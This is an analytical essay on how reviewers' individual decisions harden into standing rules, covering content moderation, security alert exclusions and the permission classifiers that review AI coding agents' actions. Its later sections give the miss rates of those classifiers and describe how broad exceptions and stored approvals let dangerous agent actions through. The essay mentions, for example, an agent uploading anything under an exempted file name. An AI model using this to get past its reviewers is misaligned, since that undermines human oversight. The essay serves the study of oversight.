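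Meta told the Board that in the second quarter of 2022 it set general criteria for adding and removing accounts. By then, according to Haugen's disclosures, the programme had grown to millions of accounts. Most protections now expire after a year unless staff renew them, but those for governments and politicians have no default expiry.

Meta's "technical corrections", a separate mechanism, came closer to a standing rule. They exempted particular accounts from particular rules, overriding nearly every attempt to enforce those rules against them. Meta applied about a thousand a day and said they mostly concerned spam and impersonation rules, where software might mistake a well-known account for a fake.

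Cross-check doesn't meet the third condition for a de facto policy, because Meta ran it officially and its senior leaders could make the final decision on a post. But a company can officially approve a programme without anyone examining the exceptions it accumulates. Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones, so the company had little way of knowing whether the exceptions were justified.

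The Oversight Board later reported that Meta had cut its list of enforcement exemptions by more than half and cleared the backlogs. By the end of 2025, software was sending accounts in the "over-enforced" category for re-evaluation before their protection expired, and flagging those that often broke the rules.

In late 2024, by contrast, Meta began a significant expansion of cross-check and reassigned the regional staff who had been proposing accounts for protection. It also downgraded its promise to separate accounts protected for human rights reasons from those protected for business reasons, and a year later it was still only assessing the idea.

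Meta required more agreement to ban an image than to give an account special protection. The Board wanted more than one employee to take part in adding each account to a list of protected accounts. Meta refused, saying this would divert staff from urgent work, and offered audits instead. Yet it told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters the kind of bank that held the cartoon.

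### Rules that began as single disputes

Platforms' general rules also grew partly out of decisions about individual posts. The legal scholar Kate Klonick traces this history in *The New Governors* (2018), using interviews with people who shaped moderation at the major platforms. In one example, two videos appeared on YouTube after the execution of Saddam Hussein in December 2006, one showing the hanging and the other the corpse. Nicole Wong, a lawyer at YouTube's owner, Google, left the video of the hanging up for its historical value and removed the other. Platforms still have to distinguish between violence that has public importance and violence that doesn't.

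Facebook's early moderators had a short list of things to delete, such as images of Hitler and naked people, and otherwise removed whatever made them feel bad. Dave Willner, who worked there at the time, told Klonick that no framework explained why those items were on the list. This worked for a small team with similar backgrounds. As Facebook gained users and moderators around the world, it replaced this approach with detailed internal rules, which Willner helped to write.

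Willner's experience suggests that a growing review team may eventually have to write down its habits, because newcomers don't share the assumptions behind them. Writing them down also gives someone the chance to reject a bad habit. But Klonick's sources were mostly people who took part in this process, and they would naturally recall the most striking disputes. Their accounts can't show what share of the rules began with a single case.

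### How often reviewers disagree

The appeals over the cartoon were an unplanned test of reviewer consistency, because reviewers judged the same image 215 times. They found it acceptable 210 times and unacceptable five times, so two of those decisions picked at random would agree about 95% of the time.

Even with agreement this high, images can be banked by mistake. If each reviewer has a 5 in 215 chance of misjudging such an image, two independent reviewers will both do so about once in 1,850 cases. A million equally harmless images would produce about 540 wrongful entries. Reviewers with the same training may share misunderstandings, which would make joint errors more common than this estimate. Meta's explanation of the cartoon is puzzling because the company blamed "a human reviewer" for an entry that should have needed two. Either the second check didn't happen or two people made the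 same mistake.

In early 2022, further review under cross-check reversed about 70% to 80% of the decisions on posts that software had selected. These rates don't measure how often two people disagree about an ordinary post, because the software selects probable mistakes and an automated system may have made the first decision.

A proper agreement study gives several people the same varied set of items and has them decide independently. Most published studies of this kind use crowdworkers or other internet users, not trained moderators. These studies often report Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of reviewers.

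| Study | Who judged | Task | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, *Ex Machina* (2017) | Crowdworkers, about ten per comment | Personal attacks in Wikipedia comments | 0.45 |
| Ross, Rist and colleagues, *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2016) | Internet users | Hate speech in German tweets about refugees | 0.18 to 0.29 |

Ross and colleagues also showed a definition of hate speech to only one of the two groups. The definition moved people's opinions somewhat towards its wording but did not make their answers more reliable. This gives reason to doubt that a short written policy will make reviewers consistent.

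Trained moderators may agree more than these participants did, since they have detailed rules and practice, but they still disagree. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Venire*, describe disagreement among Reddit's volunteer moderators as modest but concerning. They note that usually only one moderator makes each decision because teams are short of people. The rest of the team may never find out that they would have decided differently.

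### Mistakes and differences in values

Low agreement doesn't always mean someone is wrong. Adding the cartoon to the bank was an error, because nothing in Meta's rules prohibited the image. But informed people who have read the same rules can disagree about whether a video of an execution should stay online for its historical value.

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) found that participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Averaging the ratings would hide this pattern, and the average would depend on who took part.

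One way to tell careless judgements from firm opinions is to check whether people give the same answer twice. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) estimates how consistent each person is with their own earlier judgements, removes the inconsistency, and treats what remains as stable opinion. A classifier of toxic comments scored 0.95 against the usual combined labels but 0.73 against individuals' stable opinions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the disagreement was evidently not random noise, and no classifier that gives everyone the same answer could satisfy people who firmly disagree.

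A stable opinion can still be mistaken, so this method can't identify errors by itself. A practical test for a review queue is to give the reviewers the facts they lack. If one reviewer releases `billing.log` and another refuses it, both should open the file. They may agree once they find a customer's name in it. If they agree about the contents but still disagree about whether a quick fix justifies sending error logs to an outside firm, they disagree about the company's priorities. Someone with authority should then decide, because neither reviewer has simply made an error that more training would correct.

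### The influence of the previous case

A reviewer's decision sometimes depends on the one they made just before. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, found this among American asylum judges, loan officers in India and baseball umpires. Asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant if they had granted asylum to the previous one. Umpires were 1.5 points less likely to call a strike if they had called one on the previous pitch, and the effect more than doubled for pitches near the edge of the strike zone. Cameras record where each pitch goes, so the study could show that umpires called pitches in the same location differently depending on their previous call.

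Chen, Moskowitz and Shue attribute this mainly to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of similar outcomes is due to end. People who expect approvals and refusals to alternate will lean towards refusal after an approval. They can't fully rule out another explanation, that a case looks weaker when it follows a strong one. In the experiment with loan officers, the effect was larger when the officers' pay gave them less reason to be accurate.

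The gambler's fallacy makes reviewers slightly less likely to approve a request after approving the previous one, which is the opposite of a precedent's effect. It therefore can't explain how a queue becomes steadily more permissive. It could even lead a reviewer to refuse a request after fifty approvals in a row, whereas the low-prevalence effect makes reviewers less likely to refuse harmful requests. The gambler's fallacy is probably the weaker influence in most agent queues. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue found larger effects among judges who approved close to half their cases, while users of coding agents approve nearly everything.

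The order of requests can still affect which decision a queue stores. If a reviewer has just refused two uploads and releases a borderline third partly for that reason, the release may become a standing rule. Decisions on later uploads will then depend on the order in which those three arrived.

### What reuse does to disagreement

Suppose one in five reviewers would release a certain kind of upload and the rest would refuse it. If an agent requests 1,000 such uploads and each request goes to a randomly chosen reviewer, the reviewers will release 200 on average. Their decisions are inconsistent, but overall they at least reflect the balance of opinion.

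Now suppose the first decision governs all the rest. There is a 20% chance that all 1,000 uploads go ahead and an 80% chance that none do. The average is still 200 and the reviewers look perfectly consistent, but the whole policy depends on which reviewer answered first.

Many permission systems store approvals more readily than refusals, which also changes the average. If every release becomes a standing rule but every refusal applies only once, the agent will get about four refusals before the first release, and everything after that will go through.

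| What the system stores | Average number released out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 |
| The first decision, whichever way it goes | 200 |
| Every release, but no refusals | 996 |
| One release in ten, but no refusals | 960 |

In the last two cases, a minority of one in five determines the outcome of nearly every request. Even if reviewers save only a tenth of their releases, few requests come before the first saved release compared with the number that follow. The calculation assumes that the agent keeps making requests and that nobody withdraws the rule, but both are common enough for coding agents.

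The cartoon case shows the same asymmetry in reverse, because the bank stored a removal but not the restorations. The strictest judgement therefore prevailed over 210 contrary ones. Meta's "ignore" banks help because they store corrections too. If an organisation wants its standing rules to reflect its reviewers' general view, it must let refusals last as long as releases, or check whether other reviewers agree before a single decision becomes a rule.

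Copying can have a similar effect without any software. A reviewer looking for a comparable past case is more likely to find a decision that colleagues have already cited several times. Each copy makes that decision easier to find again, even if the later reviewers added no judgement of their own.

### Giving reviewers past cases to reason from

Past decisions can also help reviewers if reviewers have to compare the cases instead of repeating the earlier outcome. The Oversight Board makes such comparisons. In the cartoon case, it drew on its earlier ruling about protests in Colombia, which had stressed the public interest in criticism of a government accused of abuses. Because that ruling gave its reasons, readers can judge whether those reasons apply to a drawing of police violence.

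A 2025 Oversight Board case concerned symbols that hate groups use but that also have innocent meanings. The Board's *More Transparency Needed Over Banned Symbols Linked to Hate Groups* recommends a system to detect spikes in wrongful removals, like the one Meta had built after the cartoon case. Meta's *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025) replies that the existing system already covers symbols in its banks for dangerous organisations. The Board extended a remedy from one case to another in public, and each side explained why it should or shouldn't apply.

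Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang (2023) tested whether past cases make ordinary decision-makers more consistent. In their method, *Case Law Grounding*, people judge a new case using past judgements on specific cases, and leave a rationale that others can check. Chen and Zhang proposed it because general rules often miss details or mean different things to different people.

Agreement improved considerably, with average kappa rising by 0.263 on one task and 0.433 on the other. The larger gain would take the two reviewers in the earlier example of 100 uploads from a kappa of 0.33 to about 0.76. People's accuracy also rose, by 9.6% and 10.9%, and a language model using past cases improved by 25% and 23%.

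Accuracy in this experiment means matching the judgements the method was supposed to reproduce. The result is encouraging for a team whose past decisions are sound, but it doesn't show that reviewers would notice a bad decision. If the past cases included the mistaken removal of the police cartoon, people might agree more often because they all repeated the mistake. A useful follow-up would plant a few wrong decisions among the past cases, some with reasons and some without, and measure how often reviewers reject them.

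## Field studies of analysts in security operations centers

A security operations center (SOC) is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for signs of attack. Its analysts work through a queue of alerts, and many can also change the rules that generate the alerts. When a rule keeps flagging harmless activity, someone can write an exception so that later alerts of that kind never reach an analyst.

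### From an alert to an exception

Monitoring software raises an alert when a record of activity, such as a login, a program start or network traffic, matches a detection rule. An analyst checks the logs, finds out what the machine is for and who uses it, and either escalates the alert for investigation or closes it as a false alarm. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites a security operations center that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% came from real attacks.

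Closing an alert differs slightly from releasing a held action, because most detection rules don't stop anything and the activity has usually happened by the time an analyst reads about it. Some products do hold activity, such as intrusion prevention systems, which block suspicious network traffic, and antivirus programs, which quarantine files. Whether or not a product holds activity, a decision about one alert can lead to an exception that covers later ones.

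One form of exception is a suppression rule, which silences a detection rule under some condition. Security Onion's *Managing Alerts*, the documentation for a security monitoring product, describes suppressing a numbered rule for particular network addresses. An analyst can also edit the detection rule itself, so that it raises an alert only for

*selection* and not *filter*

where the selection describes suspicious activity and the filter describes the exceptions, or exclusions.

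Dhananjeyan and Kumaran give an example from Sigma, a public collection of detection rules. One rule raises an alert when someone deletes or disables important scheduled tasks, such as those of Microsoft's Defender antivirus. Defender's upgrades remove and then restore its tasks, so each upgrade raised an alert. In December 2022 a maintainer added a filter for machine accounts, which belong to computers rather than people. This stopped the false alarms, but the rule now also raises no alert when a machine account deletes any of the listed tasks while no upgrade is running.

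### An exception for a whole folder

Another Sigma rule shows what happens when an exception is too broad. Windows can keep snapshots of files, called shadow copies. Backup programs use them, and ransomware tampers with them just before it encrypts a victim's files. The rule raises an alert when a program loads `vss_ps.dll`, a library for working with shadow copies.

For the first fifteen months, each exclusion in this rule named a specific program. Then, on 31 October 2022, the rule gained exclusions for everything in `C:\Program Files\` and a similar folder. Suppose a company only wanted to stop alerts about its backup program, `agent.exe`. It could have written the exception in several ways:

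| Exclusion | What the rule ignores | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| `C:\Program Files\Backup\agent.exe` | One file | The rights to replace that file |
| `C:\Program Files\` | Every program in the folder and its subfolders | The rights to add a program anywhere in the folder |
| `\agent.exe` | Any program with that name, in any folder | The ability to name a file |

Ransomware that has gained administrator rights could run from `Program Files` without setting off this rule, though other rules might still catch it. The maintainers knew the exclusion was too broad, and a comment in the rule has instructions to replace the folder with the exact programs in use. The exclusion was still there three and a half years later. Organisations that copy the rule inherit it even if they have never run the software that caused the original alerts. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran say that few of these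 organisations read the changes, but they did not measure this.

They measured how easily an attacker could match the exclusions. For 64.1% of the file paths and names in Sigma's exclusions, a program without special rights could qualify by choosing the right file name or location. The same weakness could affect rules for agents. If a company exempts every upload of a file called `billing.log`, an agent can upload anything under that name.

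### What analysts mean by a false positive

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs, five of them in the UK. The 99% is one lead analyst's estimate for their own team, not a measured rate. Participants described two quite different problems when asked what they meant by a false positive.

In a *false alarm*, the rule is wrong and no security event has occurred. One SOC had a customer that sold drop tables, apparently a kind of folding side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off a database attack alarm.

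A *benign trigger* is an alert that correctly matches its rule but has a legitimate explanation. One team investigated a surge of unfamiliar network traffic and found that it came from a new security tool nobody had told them about. An incident responder said that most alarms are benign triggers. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite measurements in which 49% of alerts were correct matches with a business explanation and another 27% were real attacks that failed.

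However, some benign triggers point to real security risks. For example, some rules detect outdated versions of Java with known weaknesses. These alerts are correct, but many companies choose to accept the weaknesses and keep those versions for business reasons.

These cases need different remedies. Someone should rewrite the rule that flags furniture as an attack. The new security tool needs a narrow exception. Making an exception for old Java means accepting a risk, so a person with authority over that risk should approve it. If an analyst closes all three alerts as "false positive", a later reader can't tell which remedy applies. In a queue for agent actions, most harmless uploads would be benign triggers, because the check correctly detects that a file is leaving the network. A high release rate therefore doesn't show that the check is faulty.

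The distinction may also help explain a disagreement between studies. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) found that practitioners did not consider false positives a significant problem. People who don't count benign triggers as false positives would report fewer of them.

Alahmadi and colleagues describe pressure on analysts both to dismiss alarms and to pass them on. Some SOCs judge analysts by how many tickets they close, which rewards quick dismissals. But at companies that monitor other firms' networks, analysts fear missing something, so they pass many doubtful alarms to the customer. One such company reviews old tickets with its customers to find alarms they no longer want. The customer has agreed to any exception that comes out of this review, unlike one that an analyst writes alone to reduce the number of alarms.

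### How teams change their rules

For *Alert Alchemy* (2023), Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues interviewed 17 people from nine organisations who write or manage rules for detecting attacks in network traffic. All 17 judged a rule partly by how many alerts it raised, and 16 mentioned false positives. Only three named missed attacks as a main concern.

This imbalance is understandable, since analysts see false positives in the queue but not missed attacks. One team tests new rules on its biggest customers' networks and takes a lack of alerts as a sign that a rule is well written. A rule that never matched anything because of a typo would also pass this test. Vermeer and colleagues found almost no process for reporting missed attacks to the people who write the rules.

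Exceptions can also become broader than anyone wants because many organisations buy collections of rules from outside vendors, whose updates overwrite local edits. To exclude one harmless case, a team may have to switch off the whole rule. One analyst said the team would switch off a rule if it "doesn't let us sleep at night".

Some organisations weaken a rule but keep it running, much as hospitals downgrade an alert to a reminder. If a rule produces too many false positives, a shipping company in the study can change it from blocking traffic to only raising an alert. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) describes a SOC that treats about 9,000 of its 290,000 rules as informational. According to a SOC representative, some rules produce so many false positives that analysts use them only to hunt for threats or to support investigations that began with another alert.

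A hold that has been weakened to an alert works only if someone acts on the alert. In 2013, attackers installed software on the network of the American retailer Target to steal customers' card data. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that a tool detected the software but did not delete it, because Target's security staff had turned off automatic deletion. A SOC in Bangalore passed the alert to a second SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action.

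Vermeer and colleagues' interviewees requested better documentation, including a history of past changes, more often than any other improvement, though only six of the 17 mentioned it. Some teams already had colleagues review one another's rules. Without a record of why someone added an exception, a later analyst who wants to remove it must first work out what it was for.

### Correct closures without good reasons

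Analysts may find it hard to record the reasons for their decisions. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts at a European SOC six real cases from their own network. The analysts had 30 minutes to decide whether each was a true or false alarm and write down why. They were right in 60 of 72 decisions (83%), but gave a valid explanation for only 22 of those 60 (37%).

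In one case, developers' traffic set off alerts even though a firewall rule specifically allowed it. Eleven analysts correctly called it a false alarm, but only one explained why. Recognising a familiar pattern may be enough to close a single alert. To write an exception, an analyst has to name the feature that makes the activity harmless. Someone who knows only that the traffic looks normal might exclude everything from the developers' part of the network, including an attack.

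Two of the six cases were real threats, and four of the 24 decisions on them were wrong. Mistakes like these are more serious if they lead to an exception, because the next such threat may raise no alert.

The test may understate what the analysts knew. Five minutes per case left little time for writing, and the researchers marked strictly, rejecting explanations such as "everything is normal". The answer key is also in doubt for one case, which the paper lists as a false positive but describes in a footnote as a true alarm because the machine involved should never have produced that traffic. If the footnote is right, the share of correct decisions falls from 83% to 75%.

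### How long exceptions last

Interviews can't show how often exceptions stay in place after the reasons for them no longer apply. Analysts won't remember every exception they have written, and a working exception produces no alert to remind them. Interviews can't measure the harm either, since a SOC may never learn about an attack that an exception hid.

Version histories can show how long exceptions last. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined 8,234 changes made over nine years to the detection logic of Sigma rules. Their program found 1,642 changes that added exclusions without giving the rule anything new to detect, and 304 that withdrew exclusions. They estimate that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years.

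The counts are approximate. One of the researchers checked a sample of 120 cases by hand and couldn't decide 27 of them. Among the rest, 83% of the additions the program had identified were genuine. Nobody else labelled the sample.

When maintainers did remove an exclusion, they did so within the first year 76% of the time. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that this is because people review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exclusion prevents that alert. The coding agent Hedwig has a similar effect when it stops asking a developer for approval.

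Maintainers also do not seem to prioritize the exclusions that matter most. Exclusions lasted about as long on rules that were the only ones covering an attack technique as on rules for techniques that other rules also covered. But the first group contained only 71 exclusions, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

An old exclusion may still be needed. The filter for Defender upgrades, for example, remains useful as long as upgrades keep deleting tasks. Sigma is a shared collection, so its history doesn't show how any one company's SOC manages its own exceptions, and it doesn't record attacks. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite an experiment in which Uetz and colleagues evaded nearly half of a set of widely used rules on a live company network. The experiment shows that such rules have exploitable gaps, but not that exclusions caused them. A SOC could learn more by running its rules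 without the exclusions for a week, out of the analysts' sight, and investigating a sample of the extra alerts.

### The 3CX alerts

In March 2023, attackers used the desktop app of 3CX, a business phone software maker, to reach its customers. WA SOC's *3CX Active Intrusion Campaign* (2023), a Western Australian government advisory, reports that the malicious installer was digitally signed, normally a sign that a program comes from its stated maker. SentinelOne (2023), a security company, saw a spike in detections of the app from 22 March. Its product flagged the app's behaviour and quarantined the installers by default. A second product, Cortex XDR, also blocked the app, according to Alvarez's mailing-list post *3cx* (2023).

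On 22 March a customer asked on the 3CX forum whether other security products were flagging 3CX's app. Goodin (2023) reports in *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action* that the company did nothing for a week. Kowatek's copy of the article, *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious, but took no action*, includes the replies from 3CX's support staff, who told customers to contact SentinelOne and said it wasn't their place to comment on another company's software.

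3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, later denied that the company had ignored the alerts. Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) quotes what he told The Register, a technology news site. Galea said the company checked its app on VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus scanners on a file. The app got the all clear, so 3CX "considered the SentinelOne alert a false positive". A second check a few days later gave the same result. Galea said 3CX realised the extent of the breach only after the security company CrowdStrike supplied full details. 3CX then told customers to uninstall the desktop app and use its web version, according to Trend Micro's *Information on Attacks Involving 3CX Desktop App* (2023).

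These statements show that 3CX itself judged the alert to be false, but not that it advised customers to make exceptions for the app or that any customer made one. In the forum replies, support staff declined to judge the alert, and a customer was still trying to find out whether it was false.

The clean scans were weak evidence, because scanners that didn't recognise a new attack would also have passed the file. Repeating the check a few days later added little. Galea also said that such alerts were not unusual for internet phone apps, but the attackers had changed the software, so past false alarms were no longer a reasonable guide. An exception that identified the app only by name would have covered the malicious version as well as the earlier harmless one.

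### Releasing quarantined email

An administrator who releases a quarantined email makes much the same decision as someone reviewing a held agent action. Under the procedure in Trellix's *Managing quarantined emails*, the administrator confirms the release and may report the message as "NOT SPAM" to improve later detection. The administrator sees a warning that the email may contain live malware but does not have to give a reason.

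The person who wants a quarantined email may also release it. Microsoft's *Manage quarantined messages and files as an admin* says that administrators can release messages for any user, while users can manage most of their own, depending on the organisation's policy.

An older Microsoft page, *Use end-user spam notifications to release and report spam-quarantined messages*, describes a useful separation between releasing one message and changing the filter. "Release to Inbox" delivers the message. "Report as Not Junk" sends a copy to Microsoft's spam team, which analyses it before deciding whether to adjust the filter. An "always allow" button for an agent typically skips that review.

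There seem to be no published field studies of how well people decide which quarantined emails to release. Email companies could run one by rescanning released messages a few months later with newer detection tools and counting how many were malicious. To find the share of harmful messages that people release, they would also have to rescan the messages that stayed in quarantine.

### Systems that learn from past closures

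Some SOCs now use past closures to close new alerts automatically. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system at Sophos, which monitors other organisations' networks. For each new alert, AACT uses what analysts did with similar ones, both recently and over a longer period. Alerts count as similar if they concern the same kind of attack, or if they come from the same customer and involve the same user, machine or other entity. If AACT predicts with enough confidence that an analyst would not investigate, it can close the alert before anyone sees it.

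Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. Turcotte and colleagues report a false negative rate of 1.36%, which normally means the share of alerts deserving investigation that the system wrongly closed. In the data they used to develop AACT, analysts had investigated 13.5% of alerts. If the live alerts were similar, the system wrongly closed about 5,700 of them. The number of missed attacks would be smaller, because each investigation averaged about five alerts and any of the other alerts could have revealed the attack.

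The error rate also depends on who decides which alerts deserved investigation. AACT learns to predict analysts' actions. If analysts don't investigate an alert, Sophos immediately labels it benign. Alerts they do investigate generally get their final label after the incident review. The labels can therefore correct an analyst who investigated something harmless, but not one who dismissed a real attack. If AACT dismissed the same attack, an error rate based on these labels would count it as correct. To measure AACT's true accuracy, Sophos would need to thoroughly investigate a random sample of closed alerts, including some that analysts had closed themselves.

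As with repeated hospital alerts, AACT's success in predicting analysts' decisions doesn't prove that they follow precedent, because similar alerts often have the same harmless cause.

*REFINE* (2026), by researchers at Baidu and East China Normal University, goes further in treating past practice as the standard. It describes a language-model agent that sorts alerts using written instructions based on analysts' expertise. The system compares the instructions with analysts' decisions to find where they have diverged. This helps when the business has changed and the instructions are out of date. But if tired analysts have begun to close alerts they used to investigate, the system could wrongly treat this as a new standard.

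*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) uses a more independent test. Its benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, contains recorded activity with the attacks marked, and a system has to search the logs before deciding whether an alert needs attention. This can expose a system that dismisses real attacks, including those analysts would have dismissed too, but it can't show whether the system would recognise the harmless activity that triggers alerts at a particular company, because that depends on facts about the business that may not be in any log.

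## Approvals as training data and as a standard for automated reviewers

AACT, the system that closes security alerts at Sophos, learned from what analysts had done with earlier alerts. A company could train an automated reviewer for agent actions in the same way, using its staff's releases and refusals. If the staff released most requests after four seconds, the reviewer would learn from those quick releases too.

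Companies want automated reviewers because agents produce more work than people can check. According to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, the volume of code from AI systems "quickly exceeds the limits of thorough human oversight". Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work is too abundant or too difficult for people to check directly, and many of its methods give part of the checking to another model. That model needs a standard, and a log of past human approvals is an easy source of one.

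### Three ways into a model

Past releases can reach a model as labels, as reward or as text in a prompt.

An automated reviewer can be trained on examples that pair a proposed action with a person's decision, so that it learns to predict the decision. The coding agent Hedwig works this way, and Shukla and colleagues supply its demonstration version with 14 synthetic decisions so that it has a learned policy from the first run. Part of Wu and colleagues' permission assistant also trains on users' decisions. Both are research systems. AACT is in commercial use, but it judges security alerts, and no deployed reviewer of agent actions is known to train on users' approvals.

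*Reward for the agent.* In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, receives a number for each, and shifts towards the actions that earned higher numbers. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the code editor Cursor applies this to Tab, a feature that suggests a developer's next edit. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has probability *p* of acceptance, showing it earns on average

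0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model does best by making only suggestions with more than a 25% chance. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28) gives only about 1% more accepted suggestions, so the model mainly learned when not to make one.

Cursor also trains Composer, its coding agent, on users' responses. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. In both products, users react to code rather than release held actions.

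*Examples or rules in a prompt.* Past decisions, or rules based on them, go into the text that the model reads before it decides, so no training is needed. Claude Code's `/auto-mode-setup` command does something close to this. According to Anthropic's documentation, it drafts a description of the user's environment for auto mode's classifier, including which destinations to trust, and sometimes drafts rules as well. It draws on the user's standing "allow" rules and on the hosts, storage locations and command names in commands that Claude ran in recent sessions. The user accepts or discards the whole draft, and can edit single entries only afterwards.

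This is the clearest known path from past releases to later automated decisions in a deployed agent product. After a reviewer releases the upload of `billing.log`, the support site's address is among the recent commands. A draft could then list the site as trusted, and a developer might accept that entry along with many others. The classifier would no longer treat the site as external. The documentation doesn't explain how the command chooses which hosts to propose, and separate rules on sensitive data would still apply, so this failure is possible but hasn't been reported. It is a little worrying, though, that Claude Code suggests running the setup after auto mode has blocked several actions, when the user may mostly want the blocking to stop.

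### How the deployed reviewers decide

Auto mode's classifier follows written rules. Anthropic's March 2026 engineering article describes it as a general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, working from a prompt. The prompt is a fixed template with three slots that users can change: what to trust, what to block and which exceptions to allow. The template explains how to work out what a command really does and what counts as the user's authorisation. More than twenty default rules cover what to block, such as sending internal data outside the company.

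The article doesn't mention any training on users' approvals. It also doesn't describe how Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.6, so some indirect influence from those approvals is possible.

The classifier works in two stages. A quick first pass leans towards blocking and stops 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second pass rechecks only the actions the first one flagged, which cuts that rate to 0.4% but raises the share of dangerous actions that get through from 6.6% to 17%. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that an agent couldn't get an action released by claiming, for instance, that the user had already implicitly approved it.

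Human decisions do shape the test. The 17% miss rate was measured on 52 real actions that people had refused or flagged, and Anthropic tuned the first pass on the same set. The set could not include a dangerous action that an employee carelessly approved and nobody noticed later. The figure therefore covers only dangers that people recognised, and auto mode may do worse on others. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, found a significantly higher miss rate, partly because file edits inside a project never reach the classifier. Its scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so its result doesn't carry over to ordinary work either.

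OpenAI's equivalent for Codex is a separate agent that applies a published policy, which companies can adapt. A user who disagrees with a refusal can override it, but according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the override covers only one retry of that exact action, not similar actions later. The reviewer sees the override and can still refuse. OpenAI has thus deliberately kept overrides from becoming precedents.

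Trębacz and colleagues still used approvals to evaluate Auto-review, scoring its usability by how often it accepted actions that users had approved. It accepted 99.1%. If users approved 1,000 actions but should have refused ten of them, a reviewer that stopped exactly those ten would score 99.0%, while one that approved everything would score 100%. OpenAI limits this danger by measuring safety separately, on invented cases whose right answers it knows. A team that watched only the usability score could gradually adjust its reviewer to match its users' habits, even without training it on approvals.

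### What a faithful imitator learns

Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, reviewers would refuse 136 of 1,000 such commands, and the other 864 would enter the record as approved. A model that learned to imitate those reviewers faithfully would approve dangerous commands too.

It could even do worse than the people it imitates. If nothing in the commands distinguishes the 136 from the 864, the model's best estimate is that each has an 86.4% chance of approval. A model that always picks the likelier answer approves all 1,000, and agrees with the people 86.4% of the time. One that copies their refusal rate by refusing 13.6% at random agrees with them less often:

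0.864² + 0.136² ≈ 76.5%

Training for agreement therefore favours the model that refuses nothing.

However, the same record could train a much better reviewer. Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of permission prompts. If people refuse harmless commands at around that rate, a command with a 13.6% chance of refusal stands out, even though most people would approve it. The company could stop every command whose predicted chance of refusal is above, say, 8%. Many inattentive reviewers can together provide a useful signal if they refuse dangerous commands more often than harmless ones. To use that signal, the developer has to stop treating the most common decision as the correct one. The method fails for dangers nobody recognises, because people refuse those commands no more often than other commands.

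Approvals used as reward have a similar problem. Under Cursor's simplified formula, an agent that proposed a dangerous command to these testers would earn 0.864 − 0.25 = 0.614 on average. A harmless command with a 97% chance of approval would earn 0.72. The agent would lose little by proposing the dangerous command, and proposing nothing would earn more only if reviewers refused more than 75% of such commands. Cursor designed the formula for code suggestions, so this example illustrates the incentive but doesn't describe how any agent was trained.

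### More reviewers with the same blind spot

Having several people judge each case removes some errors. In the table below, each reviewer wrongly releases 20% of harmful uploads, and the company follows the majority. In the middle column, the reviewers' mistakes are independent. In the right-hand column, one harmful file in ten has customers' names below the part the prompt displays, so every reviewer misses it. Each reviewer also independently misses one in nine of the other harmful files, so the individual error rate is still 20%.

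| Reviewers per upload | Harmful uploads released, independent errors | Harmful uploads released, partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 25 | under 0.1% | 10.0% |

Twenty-five reviewers almost eliminate independent errors, but the figure in the right-hand column never falls below 10%, however many reviewers are added. A model trained on their combined labels will treat those files as safe, and the labels will look especially trustworthy because the reviewers all agreed.

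Voting also works only if people are right more often than they are wrong. If five reviewers each approved 86.4% of dangerous commands and their errors were independent, the majority would approve 98% of them.

People who share a queue can easily make the same mistakes because they see the same prompts, work under the same pressure and have all just approved a long run of harmless requests. Strangers can make the same mistakes too. Participants in Wu and colleagues' study usually agreed to share data that they wrongly believed was necessary, so a majority vote would mostly have approved the oversharing. More generally, in about 70% of pairs who had answered the same requests, the two people had similar preferences for at least 60% of the types of data.

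### One-sided feedback

A company sees outcomes only for the actions it released, which limits how far it can use outcomes to correct the record of past decisions. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) calls this problem selective labels: past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases. For example, a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

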